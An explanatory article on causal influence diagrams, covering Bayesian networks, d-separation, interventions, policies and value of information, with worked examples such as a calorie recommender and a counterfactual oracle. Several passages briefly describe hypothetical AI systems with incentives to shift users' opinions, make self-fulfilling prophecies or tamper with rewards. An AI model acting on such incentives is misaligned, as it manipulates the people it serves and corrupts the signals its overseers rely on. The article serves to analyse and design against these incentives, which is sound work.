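# Causal influence diagrams in AI incentive research: the formal definition and its extensions

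## Influence diagrams and causal graphs: the background

A causal influence diagram is a graph of a decision problem. Its nodes represent choices, payoffs and facts about the world, and its arrows represent causal effects. Tom Everitt, Ryan Carey and colleagues, most of them at DeepMind and the University of Oxford, have used these graphs since 2019 to work out what an AI system would gain from knowing or influencing if it is trained to maximise some objective.

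The definition of a causal influence diagram combines two older tools, the causal graph and the influence diagram. Causal modelling goes back to the biologist Sewall Wright in the 1920s, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models*. Influence diagrams come from decision analysis, which helps people choose under uncertainty. Both are easiest to understand by starting with Bayesian networks.

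### Bayesian networks

A Bayesian network starts with a directed acyclic graph: one node per variable, joined by arrows, with no route along the arrows that leads back to its own start. Each node then gets a table of probabilities. The table gives the chance of each of the node's values for every combination of values of its parents, which are the nodes with an arrow into it. Multiplying the tables together gives the joint distribution, i.e. the probability of every possible combination of values:

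$$P(x_1,\dots,x_n)=\prod_{i=1}^{n} P(x_i\mid \mathbf{pa}_i)$$

Here $\mathbf{pa}_i$ stands for the values of the parents of $X_i$.

*Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt, Ortega and colleagues, 2019) uses a standard example from the computer scientist Judea Pearl. A burglar or a small earthquake can set off an alarm, and the alarm can lead the security company to call. The joint probability is P(burglar) × P(earthquake) × P(alarm | burglar, earthquake) × P(call | alarm). If each variable is yes or no, a full table for all four needs 15 numbers. The network needs only 8: one for the burglar, one for the earthquake, four for the alarm and two for the call.

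That saving comes from the missing arrows. Leaving out an arrow from burglar to call assumes that the burglar affects the call only through the alarm. Including an arrow is a much weaker assumption, since the numbers in the table could still give it no effect. In *Model Building with Belief Networks and Influence Diagrams*, Shachter says that the network makes strong assertions about which variables are irrelevant to each other and only weak ones about which are relevant.

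A graph without cycles can still represent feedback, such as prices and quantities affecting each other. Shachter gives each period its own nodes, so that today's price affects tomorrow's quantity and no arrow has to point backwards in time.

### Chains, forks, colliders and d-separation

The graph largely determines when learning one variable provides information about another, even before any probabilities are specified. Any path through the graph breaks up into overlapping pieces of three nodes, each with one of three possible shapes.

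In a **chain**, A → B → C, A influences C through B. Shachter's example is a stock whose value yesterday affects its value today, which affects its value tomorrow. Yesterday's value helps to predict tomorrow's only if today's is unknown.

In a **fork**, A ← B → C, B is a common cause of A and C. For example, a coin's bias affects the result of every spin. Many coins favour one side when spun, so a run of early heads is evidence that a coin favours heads, and therefore evidence about the next spin. Someone who already knew the coin's bias would learn nothing about one spin from another.

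A **collider**, A → B ← C, has a common effect in the middle, and here the two ends are unrelated until somebody observes the middle. Shachter describes a woman who starts sneezing at a friend's house, either because of a cold or because of an allergy to cats. If, to use made-up numbers, a cold and an allergic reaction each have an independent 10% chance, and she sneezes exactly when she has at least one of them, then she sneezes with probability 19%. Given that she sneezes, the chance of a cold is 10/19, or about 53%. If she then finds out that she is having an allergic reaction, the chance of a cold falls back to 10%, because the allergy already explains the sneeze.

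The test called **d-separation** extends these three cases to whole graphs. Take a path between two variables, ignoring which way the arrows point. In the version that Hammond, Fox and colleagues (2023), in *Reasoning about Causality in Games*, give, a set **Z** of observed variables blocks the path if the path contains either

- a chain or a fork whose middle node is in **Z**, or
- a collider whose middle node is not in **Z**, and none of whose middle node's descendants is in **Z** either.

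If **Z** blocks every path between X and Y, then **Z** d-separates them. Otherwise they are d-connected.

A longer version of the sneezing example uses the whole definition. Suppose the woman also notices scratches on the furniture. The path from the cold to the scratches is cold → sneezing ← allergy ← cat → scratches. Before she sneezes, the collider at "sneezing" blocks this path, so the scratches are not evidence about whether she has a cold. Her sneeze opens the path. The scratches now suggest a cat, which suggests an allergic reaction and makes a cold less likely. If she then sees the cat, the path is blocked at the fork, and the scratches provide no further evidence about the cold.

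Everitt and colleagues restate the standard result in their 2019 paper. If **Z** d-separates X and Y, the two are independent given **Z** whatever numbers are in the tables. If it does not, *some* choice of numbers makes them dependent, but they may still be independent under others. Shachter gives an example in which two fair coins are spun and a prize is paid if they match. There is an arrow from the first coin to the prize, but seeing the first coin land heads leaves the chance of winning at one half. Research on AI incentives has a similar limit, because one can sometimes prove from a graph alone that an incentive is impossible, but otherwise can prove only that it is possible.

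### Observing and intervening

The discussion so far has been about evidence, which is different from acting on the world. A fuel gauge that reads "full" is a good reason to believe that the tank is full, but pushing the needle up by hand does not add petrol.

Hammond, Everitt and colleagues give a numerical example in the introductory post *Causality*. A sprinkler is on 30% of the time. The grass always becomes green if the sprinkler is on, and becomes green with probability 30% if it is off, so the overall probability of green grass is 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.3 = 51%. Somebody who sees green grass should therefore put the probability that the sprinkler was on at 0.30/0.51, or about 59%. Somebody who paints the grass green has learned nothing about the sprinkler, so they should keep their estimate at 30%.

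Painting the grass green is a **hard intervention**, written do(G = green). A hard intervention fixes a variable's value, discards its probability table and removes the arrows into it, but leaves every other table unchanged. For example, do(S = on) raises the probability that the sprinkler is on from 30% to 100%. Under the grass's own table, the grass is then certain to be green.

A **soft intervention** changes how a variable depends on its parents and need not fix its value. Suppose the owner sows a hardier grass that has an 80% chance of being green without the sprinkler. The chance of green grass rises to 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.8 = 86%, and the grass still responds to the sprinkler. One formula from Hammond and colleagues covers both kinds of intervention:

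$$P_{\mathcal{I}}(\mathbf{v})=\prod_{Y\in\mathbf{Y}}\mathcal{I}(y\mid\mathbf{pa}^*_Y)\cdot\prod_{V\in\mathbf{V}\setminus\mathbf{Y}}P(v\mid\mathbf{pa}_V)$$

The set **Y** contains the variables that the intervention changes, and $\mathcal{I}$ supplies their new tables. The star indicates that their new parents may differ from the old ones. A hard intervention is the special case in which the new table puts all the probability on a single value.

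The joint distribution alone does not determine what an intervention will do. The arrow in the sprinkler network can be reversed to run from grass to sprinkler, with a 51% chance that the grass is green and the sprinkler on in 59% of the green cases and none of the others. Up to rounding, this gives the same joint distribution as the original network, so no amount of passive observation could distinguish the two. But in the reversed network, switching on the sprinkler leaves the chance of green grass at 51%. A network whose arrows correctly represent the effects of interventions is called a causal Bayesian network.

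A structural causal model makes each variable a deterministic function of its parents and a noise variable, so all the randomness comes from the noise. The noise stays fixed when a variable is changed, so the model can also be used to answer counterfactual questions, such as whether green grass would still have been green if the sprinkler had been off.

### Influence diagrams as a tool for deciding

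Decision analysts developed similar diagrams for practical work. *A Review of Representation Issues and Modeling Challenges with Influence Diagrams* (Bielza, Gómez and Shenoy, 2011) dates their first use to 1973. The Decision Analysis Group at Stanford Research Institute was modelling political conflicts in the Persian Gulf for the US Defense Intelligence Agency, to see whether the subject deserved more intelligence resources. A group member named Miller invented the notation, Ronald Howard coined the name, and the first paper was classified. The field treats Howard and Matheson's *Influence Diagrams* (1984), reprinted in the journal *Decision Analysis* in 2005, as its founding document. Howard and Matheson wanted a description formal enough for a computer to use and simple enough for people with no technical training to understand.

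The alternative at the time was the decision tree, which has a separate branch for every possible course of events and becomes unmanageably large as variables are added. An influence diagram shows each variable only once. It is a Bayesian network with extra nodes for decisions and payoffs, and an arrow from a variable into a decision means that the decision-maker will know the variable's value before choosing.

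Shachter's standard illustration is a woman picking a holiday activity. The weather affects the forecast, which she sees before choosing, and her satisfaction depends on the weather and the activity. The question is how much the forecast is worth to her. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the weather is nice with probability 60%, the beach is worth 10 in nice weather and 0 in bad, and the museum is worth 5 in either.

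| What she knows when she chooses | Best plan | Expected satisfaction |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Beach | 6 |
| A forecast that is right 80% of the time | Follow the forecast | 7 |
| The weather itself | Beach if nice, museum if not | 8 |

The forecast is worth 1 to her, and a perfect clairvoyant would be worth 2. Decision analysts call these amounts the value of information. Each row of the table corresponds to the same diagram with one arrow added or removed.

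Analysts found influence diagrams very useful with clients. Bielza and colleagues cite one professional, Buede, who rated them almost as indispensable as his laptop. Influence diagrams had less effect on computer science, where Bayesian networks had a firmer mathematical foundation and drew most of the research.

### From advising a person to predicting a system

In all of this work, the diagram is a tool for the decision-maker. The probabilities represent her beliefs, and the payoffs represent her preferences. If someone else's choice matters, the diagram includes it as an uncertainty. Shachter notes, for example, that when a clinic is deciding whether to offer a screening test, the patient's later choice of treatment is no longer a decision node, because the clinic does not control it.

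Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021), in *Agent Incentives*, instead use influence diagrams to help an outsider predict what a machine learning system will do. The decision node belongs to the system, and the payoff is whatever objective its designers train it on. Their examples include an algorithm that picks posts for a user and is scored on clicks. The designers want it to match posts to the user's interests without shifting the user's opinions to make clicks easier to get. They want to know beforehand whether the objective rewards shifting those opinions.

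If the holidaymaker is replaced by a booking system that scores points for her satisfaction, the forecast is still worth exactly 1. This value can now be used to predict that a well-trained system will use the forecast if it has access to it. The prediction depends on successful training because the definitions concern optimal policies, and a badly trained system might ignore information that would help it. Studying what a system could gain by *influencing* a variable also requires arrows that represent causes, which influence diagrams in general do not guarantee.

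The 2019 paper has a running example that is simpler than the click-seeking algorithm, and the sections below will keep coming back to it. (The researchers' own page, Causal Incentives, now lists that paper as superseded by the 2021 one, but the example is still the easiest to work with.) A machine learning system recommends how many calories a user should eat per day, and its score is the user's fitness. The right intake depends on how physically active the user is. The system cannot measure activity. It sees only a step count from a fitness tracker, which is a decent but imperfect stand-in. In arrows:

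- physical activity → step count → calorie recommendation → fitness
- physical activity → fitness

This has the same structure as the holiday problem, with physical activity in place of the weather and the step count in place of the forecast. Everitt and colleagues then add a node for a noisy estimate of the distance walked, computed only from the step count. The estimate carries information about activity, but its only connection to activity runs through the step count, which the system already observes. The path is therefore blocked, and observing the estimate too would not improve the system's score under any choice of numbers. Activity itself has an arrow straight into fitness, and no observation can block a single arrow. Under at least some choices of numbers, the system would score higher if it could observe activity directly.

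## The diagram: chance, decision and utility nodes

So far the calorie recommender is only a list of arrows. It becomes a causal influence diagram once we mark which node is the choice and which is the payoff. In 2019 Everitt and colleagues gave the definition in two stages, first a graph without numbers and then a model that adds them.

### The graph

A **CID graph** has four parts:

$$G=(\mathbf{W},E,\mathbf{D},\mathbf{U})$$

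- **W** is the set of all the nodes and E is the set of arrows between them. Together they form a causal graph, so the arrows represent causal effects and there are no cycles.
- **D** is an ordered set of decision nodes from **W**.
- **U** is a set of utility nodes, also from **W**. No node can be both a decision and a utility.
- Every other node in **W** is a chance node.

The fitness tracker looks like this:

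| Node | Type | Arrows into it |
|---|---|---|
| Physical activity (A) | Chance | None |
| Step count (S) | Chance | From A |
| Calorie recommendation (C) | Decision | From S (information link) |
| Fitness (F) | Utility | From A and C |

In symbols, **W** = {A, S, C, F}, E = {A→S, S→C, A→F, C→F}, **D** = {C} and **U** = {F}.

A chance node represents a fact that the system does not choose and is not itself part of the score. The system may or may not observe it. Activity and step count are both chance nodes, and only the arrow from S to C shows that the system observes step count but not activity. A decision node is a variable whose value an agent chooses. A utility node is a number that the agent tries to maximise, and if there are several, the agent maximises their expected sum.

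These types describe a node's role in a problem, so the same event can have different types in different problems. *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour* (Carey, Langlois and colleagues, 2020) starts from an ordinary causal model in which putting a lecture online affects attendance and test results. It then redraws the model as the lecturer's problem, which makes going online a decision and the test results a utility but leaves attendance unchanged. In a military deterrence example from *Graphical Models for Decision-Making* (Vonk, Gonzalez Soto and Kononova, 2025), an adversary's attack is a chance node when only the defender is choosing, and a decision node when the adversary is treated as a second agent.

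Drawing conventions vary a little. In the 2019 paper, decisions are blue rectangles, utilities are yellow octagons, and chance nodes are white circles or rounded rectangles. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2021) uses squares for decisions, diamonds for utilities and circles for chance nodes. Hammond and colleagues use the same shapes in their 2023 paper on causal games, and colours to show which agent owns a node.

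An arrow has two possible readings, depending on where it ends. If it ends at a chance or utility node, it represents a causal effect, e.g. more activity leads to more steps. If it ends at a decision node, it is an information link: the agent will know the value at the other end when it chooses. Papers often draw these links with dots. (Hammond and colleagues also use dotted arrows in one diagram for dependencies that they can safely delete, so it is worth checking the caption.)

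The information links into a decision determine everything that the choice can respond to. As with other arrows, a missing link makes the stronger claim. With no link from A to C, two users with the same step count will get the same treatment, however different their actual activity is. (The recommendation could still be random, but the randomness can't track activity.)

The diagram can't contain cycles, which rules out some links. For example, the recommender can't observe the fitness that results from its own recommendation, because an arrow from F to C would complete a cycle. If it is supposed to learn from yesterday's fitness, the diagram needs a separate set of nodes for yesterday.

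### The model

A **CID model** adds a parameterisation P to the graph:

$$M=(\mathbf{W},E,\mathbf{D},\mathbf{U},P)$$

P gives every node a finite set of possible values, which must be real numbers for utility nodes. It also gives a conditional distribution $P(x\mid\mathbf{pa}_X)$ for every node *except* the decisions. With some invented numbers, the fitness tracker could have this parameterisation:

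- **Activity** is high for half of users and low for the rest.
- **Step count** is high for 90% of active users and 20% of inactive ones.
- **Recommendation** can be 2,000 or 2,500 calories. It has no probabilities.
- **Fitness** is 10 if an active user gets 2,500 calories or an inactive user gets 2,000, and 4 otherwise.

To find out whether a system would benefit from observing something, Everitt and colleagues compare the best achievable score with and without an information link. They can add or remove the link without changing P, because the link affects only the decision's parents and P has no distribution for the decision.

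With the link from the step count, the best plan is to recommend 2,500 calories when the count is high and 2,000 when it is low. This suits the user 85% of the time, so the expected fitness is 0.85 × 10 + 0.15 × 4 = 9.1. Without the link, either recommendation is right half the time and the expected fitness is 7. If the system could see activity itself, it would always be right and the expected fitness would be 10. All three figures use the same distributions for activity, step count and fitness. Removing the arrow from activity to step count, however, would require a new distribution for the step count.

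An agent can pick the best policy for a model without knowing exactly how every node depends on its parents. Everitt and colleagues represent an unknown dependence by giving the node an extra parent, an unobserved chance node called Θ. Suppose 10% of trackers are faulty and nobody can tell which. Θ is then "faulty" with probability 10%, and the step count has one set of probabilities for faulty trackers and another for working ones. No link runs from Θ to the recommendation, so the agent has to reason from the prior probability and whatever evidence it sees.

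### What it means for a graph to "admit" an incentive

Keeping the graph separate from the model is useful because people can often guess what affects what but rarely know the exact probabilities. If they are also unsure about the structure, they can draw several graphs and repeat the analysis for each.

A graph has the same limit here as in d-separation. It can be used to rule out an incentive, but not to show that a particular system has one. This is why a graph is said only to **admit** an incentive, which means that *at least one* model with that graph has it.

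A graph admits an incentive if at least one model with that graph has the incentive, and that model need not be realistic. Everitt and colleagues prove their 2019 result about observation with a construction that can be applied to the fitness tracker. Every variable is either 1 or −1. Activity takes either value with equal probability, the step count always equals activity, and fitness is activity multiplied by the recommendation. An agent that sees the step count can recommend the same value and always get a fitness of 1. An agent that doesn't see it gets 1 or −1 with equal probability, for an average of 0. This model is unrealistic, but it is enough to show that the graph admits an incentive to observe the step count.

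Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that their graphical tests can overestimate incentives, because a diagram may admit an incentive that does not exist. Christopher Meek proved that d-connected variables are dependent under almost all choices of probabilities. Everitt and colleagues suggest that his theorem could probably be adapted to incentives, which would mean that such overestimates are rare.

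This looks too optimistic for observation. Suppose 2,500 calories gives active users a fitness of 10 and inactive users 6, while 2,000 calories gives them 4 and 5 respectively. Then 2,500 is better for everyone, so the step count is useless to the recommender, even though it is still good evidence about activity. Changing any of the numbers slightly doesn't alter this. A whole range of models therefore lacks the incentive, and the graph alone doesn't show whether a model has it.

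The terminology can also be confusing because it changes between papers. The 2019 paper describes a graph as "compatible with" an incentive, as do Carey and colleagues. In *Agent Incentives* (2021), Everitt and colleagues write that a graph "admits" an incentive, and reserve "compatible" for the relation between a model and its graph.

### How the definition changed

The versions differ in more than wording:

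| Version | Third node type | May utility nodes have children? | Distributions or functions | Decisions and agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everitt and colleagues, 2019 | Chance | Yes | Distributions | Several decisions allowed, results for one; one agent |
| Carey and colleagues, 2020 | Structure | No | Functions with noise variables | Several decisions allowed, incentives defined for one; one agent |
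| Everitt and colleagues, 2021 (*Agent Incentives*) | Structure | No | Functions with noise variables | Several decisions allowed, results for one; one agent |
| Everitt and colleagues, 2021 (revised reward-tampering paper) | Chance | Yes, in its diagrams | Distributions | Several decisions; one agent |
| Hammond and colleagues, 2023 | Chance | The definition contains no ban | Distributions, or functions in the structural version | Several decisions; several agents |
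| Vonk and colleagues, 2025 | Chance | The definition contains no ban | Distributions | Several decisions; several agents |

"Structure node" and "chance node" mean the same thing, so the change of name has no effect beyond causing some confusion. With functions, the modeller can ask counterfactual questions, but has to specify more than a distribution.

The theorems are simpler when limited to one decision. Everitt and colleagues argue in 2021 that one decision is enough for supervised learning and for contextual bandits, where a system sees some context and makes a choice with an immediate payoff. A single decision can also represent a Markov decision process (MDP) if it is the choice of a whole policy at the start. The individual actions then no longer appear as decisions, so the diagram doesn't show what information would be useful to the agent at, say, step 5.

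Markov decision processes (MDPs) also led to the disagreement about the children of utility nodes. They are the standard model in reinforcement learning. At each step, an agent sees the state of its environment, takes an action and receives a reward. The state and action determine the probabilities for the next state. A causal influence diagram of an MDP has a separate state, action and reward node for each time step, and the reward nodes are utility nodes.

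If the agent sees the states and knows how rewards depend on them, the reward nodes don't need any children, because the agent would learn nothing new from seeing a reward. But an agent that is still learning how rewards depend on states has to see its rewards, so the diagram needs an information link from each reward to later actions. The revised reward-tampering paper includes diagrams of both situations.

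A toy example shows how a link into a decision can change the reward an agent expects. One of two boxes pays 1 each time it is opened and the other pays nothing, with equal odds for which is which. An agent chooses one box to open in each of two rounds. If there is a link from the first reward to the second choice, the agent sees that reward before choosing again. It can then stay with a box that paid or switch away from one that didn't, so it expects 0.5 from the first round and 1 from the second, for a total of 1.5. Without the link, it expects only 1.

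The 2021 *Agent Incentives* definition does not allow utility nodes to have children. The older literature on influence diagrams often imposes the same restriction and requires utilities to be deterministic functions of their parents. In 2019 Everitt and colleagues dropped both restrictions, arguing that they were unnecessary and made MDPs awkward to draw.

An easy workaround is to replace the reward with a chance node that has the same parents, probabilities and children, then attach a new utility node that copies its value. The agent in the box example now observes the chance node, and its expected total is 1.5 again. This works for any diagram, so the ban doesn't reduce what the diagrams can represent. However, the workaround adds one node per reward, which makes the diagram messy when an episode has a thousand steps.

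Allowing utility nodes to have children also has a drawback, because a single node then combines two reasons an agent might want to influence a reward: its direct contribution to utility and its later effects. If a chance node represents the reward and a separate utility node copies its value, different arrows from the chance node represent these two reasons.

The revised reward-tampering paper takes its graphical test for instrumental goals from *Agent Incentives*, but the theorem behind the test doesn't strictly cover the revised paper's diagram of an MDP with unknown rewards, because that diagram has several decisions and has rewards with children. The consequences are limited, because Everitt and colleagues use their diagrams only to show that an instrumental goal is *absent*. For that they mostly need the fact that an action can only affect what is downstream of it.

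By 2025 the wording had settled, at least outside the original group. Vonk and colleagues use chance, decision and utility nodes. Following Hammond and colleagues, they define a causal game as an influence diagram with several agents that becomes a causal Bayesian network whatever strategies the agents choose. This formal definition includes the requirement that the arrows be causal, which distinguishes a causal game from a multi-agent influence diagram. Vonk and colleagues' informal explanation is less reliable. They describe a causal game as a more abstract multi-agent influence diagram whose decisions have no parameters yet, but multi-agent influence diagrams already leave the decisions open.

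### A reward that changes what happens next

In the box example, the reward mattered later because the agent learned from it. A reward can also have physical consequences. Take a trading program whose reward each day is that day's profit. On day one it can make a safe trade with a profit of 2, or a risky one with an even chance of 3 or 0. If it makes 3, it has enough capital for a larger trade on day two, which earns another 4. Otherwise it earns nothing on day two. The arrows are:

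- trade → day-one profit → capital → day-two profit

This satisfies the 2019 definition without changes. The safe trade is worth 2, and the risky one is worth 1.5 + 0.5 × 4 = 3.5.

Replacing the arrow from day-one profit to capital with one from the trade to capital would keep the utility nodes childless. The risky trade would then give a 50% chance of enough capital. The expected totals would still be correct, at 2 and 3.5, because the expected value of a sum doesn't depend on how its parts are correlated.

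But the altered diagram misrepresents the causation. Suppose a regulator confiscates the first day's profit after a risky trade, which is the intervention do(day-one profit = 0). In the original diagram, there is then no capital for the larger trade, so the total is 0. In the altered diagram, the program still has a 50% chance of the larger trade, so the expected total is 2. Comparing scores would never reveal this mistake. The copying trick avoids it because day-one profit stays in the diagram as a chance node that affects capital.

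### An environment whose structure changes

The definition works much less well when an earlier outcome determines which arrows exist. Everitt and colleagues list this among the limitations of their 2019 paper and recommend decision trees and game trees instead. The same paper contains a good example of such a case.

A system that answers questions might get a reward of 1 for a correct answer and −1 for a wrong one. If people read its answers and act on them, it could earn rewards by making self-fulfilling prophecies. Stuart Armstrong's proposed fix, the counterfactual oracle, flips a biased coin for each question. On heads, people read the answer but the reward is always 0. On tails, nobody reads the answer, and the system gets its reward once the truth is known.

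Suppose the question is whether a share price will rise, and the price has a 60% chance of rising if nobody reads the answer. If people read the answer, they trade on it and make it come true, so an ordinary question-answering system gets a reward of 1 whatever it answers. With a coin that lands heads 90% of the time, "rise" has an expected reward of 0.1 × (0.6 − 0.4) = 0.02, and "fall" has −0.02. Influencing the price doesn't increase the system's reward, so it does best by giving the answer that is more likely to be right if nobody reads it.

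Everitt and colleagues draw two diagrams, one for heads and one for tails. The heads diagram has no arrows into the reward, and the tails diagram has no arrow from the answer to the state of the world. Neither contains a path from the answer through the world to the reward, so influencing the world cannot be an instrumental goal in either.

A single diagram of the whole procedure, with the coin as a chance node, needs an arrow from answer to price, because the answer affects the price on heads. It also needs an arrow from price to reward, because the price affects the reward on tails. The graph therefore contains the path answer → price → reward, and it admits the incentive that the coin was supposed to remove. The two arrows are never active at the same time, but this is recorded only in the probability tables, not in the graph.

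Two diagrams are enough here because the coin is independent of the answer. If the system's own earlier decision determined which arrows exist, analysing the diagrams separately would omit the choice between them, which would be part of the problem. The causal Bayesian game, a related tool described by Vonk and colleagues, has a similar limit. It gives each agent beliefs about which of several graphs is true, which suits uncertainty about a structure that the agents' actions don't alter.

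Hammond and colleagues point out two other situations where trees work better. The first is a process that can stop early. If a user deletes the fitness app on day one, a tree can end that branch, but a diagram of a month's use still has a step count for day 30, and the modeller has to invent a value for it, such as "none". The second is a dependence whose direction can vary. Suppose two shops sell the same product, and whichever opens later matches the other's price. Each price sometimes depends on the other, but drawing both arrows would create a cycle. The modeller could use "first price" and "second price" as the nodes instead, but then there is no single node to intervene on for a particular shop's price.

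The drawback of trees is their size. A full tree for 20 yes-or-no variables has 2²⁰ branches, about a million, while the diagram has 20 nodes. Hammond and colleagues mention the compromise of keeping the diagram but storing each node's probabilities as a small tree. In the oracle example, the tree for the reward would split first on the coin, and then on the price only if the coin lands tails. This shows that the reward doesn't depend on the price when the coin lands heads, but the arrows stay the same, so a test that uses only the graph will still find the path from the answer to the reward.

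## Policies as interventions on decision nodes

A CID model has probabilities for every node except the decisions. In 2019 Everitt and colleagues explained this by saying that agents make their decisions from outside the model. Older influence diagrams also leave out probabilities for decisions. For example, *Decision-Theoretic Foundations for Causal Reasoning* (Heckerman and Shachter, 1995) attaches distributions only to the chance nodes.

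A **policy**, π, fills the gap. It supplies a distribution π(d | **pa**_D) for each decision node, which gives the chance of each choice for every combination of values of the node's parents. (If an agent has several decisions, its policy contains one decision rule for each.) Every node then has a distribution, so the diagram becomes an ordinary causal Bayesian network with this joint distribution:

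$$P(\mathbf{w}\mid\pi)=\prod_{X\in\mathbf{W}\setminus\mathbf{D}}P(x\mid\mathbf{pa}_X)\cdot\prod_{D\in\mathbf{D}}\pi(d\mid\mathbf{pa}_D)$$

This formula has the same form as the one for a soft intervention. One product contains the unchanged tables, and the other contains the tables supplied from outside. Choosing a policy is therefore a soft intervention on the decision node, and Hammond and colleagues note that influence diagrams effectively model decisions as causal interventions. A policy that always makes the same choice is a hard intervention. *Functional Causal Bayesian Optimization* (2023) likewise treats do(X = x) as a rule for setting X that takes no inputs.

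Policies differ from soft interventions in two ways. A soft intervention usually replaces an existing table, but a decision node has no table to replace. A soft intervention can also give a node new parents, whereas a policy can use only the parents that the decision already has. The 2019 paper uses the term "soft intervention" only for changes to non-decision nodes, so it doesn't apply the term to policies, even though the mathematics is equivalent.

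The **expected utility** of a policy, which the 2019 paper also calls its value, is the expected sum of the utility nodes. An **optimal policy** is one that makes this as large as possible:

$$V^{\pi}=\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{U\in\mathbf{U}}U\;\Big|\;\pi\Big],\qquad \pi^*\in\arg\max_{\pi}V^{\pi}$$

### The fitness tracker with numbers

In a simpler version of the calorie recommender, activity, step count and recommendation are each either high or low. Activity is high with probability 0.5, and the step count matches it with probability 0.8. Utility is 1 if the recommendation matches activity and 0 otherwise, so the expected utility is the probability of a correct recommendation.

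The recommendation has one parent, the step count, so a policy consists of two numbers. Let p be the chance of a high recommendation after a high count, and q the chance after a low count.

| Activity | Step count | Probability | Chance of a correct recommendation |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | High | 0.4 | p |
| High | Low | 0.1 | q |
| Low | High | 0.1 | 1 − p |
| Low | Low | 0.4 | 1 − q |

Multiplying the last two columns and adding up the rows gives

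$$V^{\pi}=0.4p+0.1q+0.1(1-p)+0.4(1-q)=0.5+0.3(p-q)$$

The best policy is to follow the step count (p = 1, q = 0), which yields 0.8. A constant recommendation has p = q and yields 0.5, as does flipping a coin. Going against the step count yields 0.2. Randomising can't beat the best deterministic policy here, because the formula is linear in both p and q. This is true of any diagram with one decision.

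The table also shows that a policy can use only the decision's parents. Setting p to 1 for active users and 0 for inactive ones would yield a perfect score of 1, but the diagram allows no such policy. The system can't distinguish active from inactive users when both have a high count, so p must be the same in both of those rows.

*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) notes in its restatement of the definitions that any variable not downstream of a decision has the same probabilities under every policy. For example, activity and the step count are each high half the time, whatever the system recommends.

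### Seeing a high count and forcing one

Suppose the system's recommendation follows the step count. Among users with a high count, activity is high with probability 0.4/0.5 = 0.8, so the recommendation is correct with that probability.

Now suppose somebody shakes every tracker until it shows a high count, which is the intervention do(step count = high). This cuts the arrow from activity to step count but does not change the policy. The system recommends high to everyone, which is correct for the half of users who are active. The expected utility is 0.5, even though the system observes the same value in both cases.

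For other interventions, it matters whether the agent can adapt. *Discovering Agents* (2022) uses Hammond and colleagues' distinction between pre-policy interventions, which happen before the agent selects its policy, and post-policy interventions, which happen afterwards. The distinction makes no difference for the shaken trackers, because even a system that adapts to the shaking can't do better than 0.5. But suppose a bug swaps "high" and "low" on 60% of trackers at random, on top of their ordinary errors. The count then matches activity with probability 0.4 × 0.8 + 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.44. A system that already follows the count and can't adapt drops to 0.44, while one that can adapt reverses its response to the count and gets 0.56.

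Friedl and colleagues build this kind of adaptation into their definition of an agent as a map from interventions to policies. They call an agent robustly capable if it produces an optimal policy for every intervention. In one of their examples, a system answers questions about the weather using a station's reports, and learns that the station's wind gauge has jammed and always shows "no wind". If another station's measurements determine its score, a robustly capable system stops repeating the gauge's reading and relies instead on how often there is wind and on what the other instruments suggest.

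### No default behaviour

Leaving the decision unspecified also has a drawback, because the agent can't choose to leave the variable alone. *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) says that when variables already have natural behaviour, controlling only some of them can outperform controlling all of them.

Suppose users already choose their own calorie intake, and their appetite leads them to the right amount 90% of the time. A program that sets their intake from the step count would reduce this to 80%. But if calorie intake is a decision node, the diagram doesn't show what users would do without the program, so "don't interfere" is not an available policy.

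The modeller can fix this by adding a chance node for the user's own preference and giving the program a third option, "leave it to the user". *A Decision-Based View of Causality* (Heckerman and Shachter, 1994) uses a similar device called a set decision, which is a decision node with one option for each value of a variable, plus the option "do nothing". A set decision turns an intervention into a decision, which is the reverse of treating a policy as an intervention.

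### The value of information

The main benefit of not specifying a distribution for a decision node is that adding an information link gives the agent more policies to choose from without changing the rest of the model.

This makes it possible to put a number on an observation. Take a node X that is not downstream of the decision D, so that a link from X to D can't create a cycle. The **value of information** of X is the difference between the best achievable scores with and without the link:

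$$\text{VoI}(X)=V^*_{X\to D}-V^*_{X\not\to D}$$

All other links stay the same in both terms. The 2019 paper says that the agent has an observation incentive for X if this difference is greater than zero, while the 2021 *Agent Incentives* paper says that X has value of information. The fitness tracker has four possible sets of links:

| What the system observes | Best expected utility |
|---|---|
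| Nothing | 0.5 |
| Step count | 0.8 |
| Activity | 1 |
| Step count and activity | 1 |

The step count is worth 0.3 by itself, and adding activity is worth another 0.2. If activity is added first, it is worth 0.5 and the step count adds nothing. The value of an observation therefore depends on what the agent already observes.

Everitt et al. (2021) call an observation **material** if removing its link to the decision lowers the best achievable score. The step count is material only when the system can't observe activity.

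Deleting every immaterial link at once can lower the system's score, even when deleting any single one would not. Suppose each user has a second tracker that also matches activity 80% of the time, with errors independent of the first. The two trackers agree 68% of the time, and when they agree they are right about 94% of the time. When they disagree, the system can only guess. Its overall score is 0.64 + 0.32 × 0.5 = 0.8, the same as with one tracker. Neither tracker is material, because removing either one leaves the score at 0.8, but removing both lowers it to 0.5.

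### The graphical test

Materiality depends on the numbers. The corresponding test for a graph uses d-separation. In the 2021 paper, an observation X is **nonrequisite** if the decision and the *other* observations block every path from X to any utility that the decision can affect. Otherwise, X is **requisite**. If **O** stands for all the parents of the decision D except X, and **T** for the utility nodes downstream of D, then X is nonrequisite when

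$$X\perp\mathbf{T}\mid\mathbf{O}\cup\{D\}$$

To test a variable that the agent doesn't yet observe, add the information link first.

The details of the formula matter:

- The test ignores utilities that the decision can't affect. If the score included a bonus for being active, seeing the step count would help to predict the bonus but would not help to increase it.
- Conditioning on the decision blocks the path step count → recommendation → fitness. That path exists only because the system uses the count, so it isn't a reason to want the count.
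- X itself has to be left out of the conditioning set. According to Everitt and colleagues, an earlier criterion by Nielsen and Jensen conditions on all of the decision's parents. Taken literally, it therefore fails to detect observations that are plainly useful.

The step count is connected to fitness through activity, which is an unobserved fork. This path is open, so the step count is requisite. The 2019 paper adds other nodes to the example, including dirty gym clothes, a side effect of some kinds of activity. They are also connected to fitness through activity, so the system could benefit from observing them even though it already has the step count.

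The tracker's firmware has no connection to the user's activity, but both affect the step count. This makes the step count a collider on the path firmware → step count ← activity → fitness, which is open because the system observes the step count.

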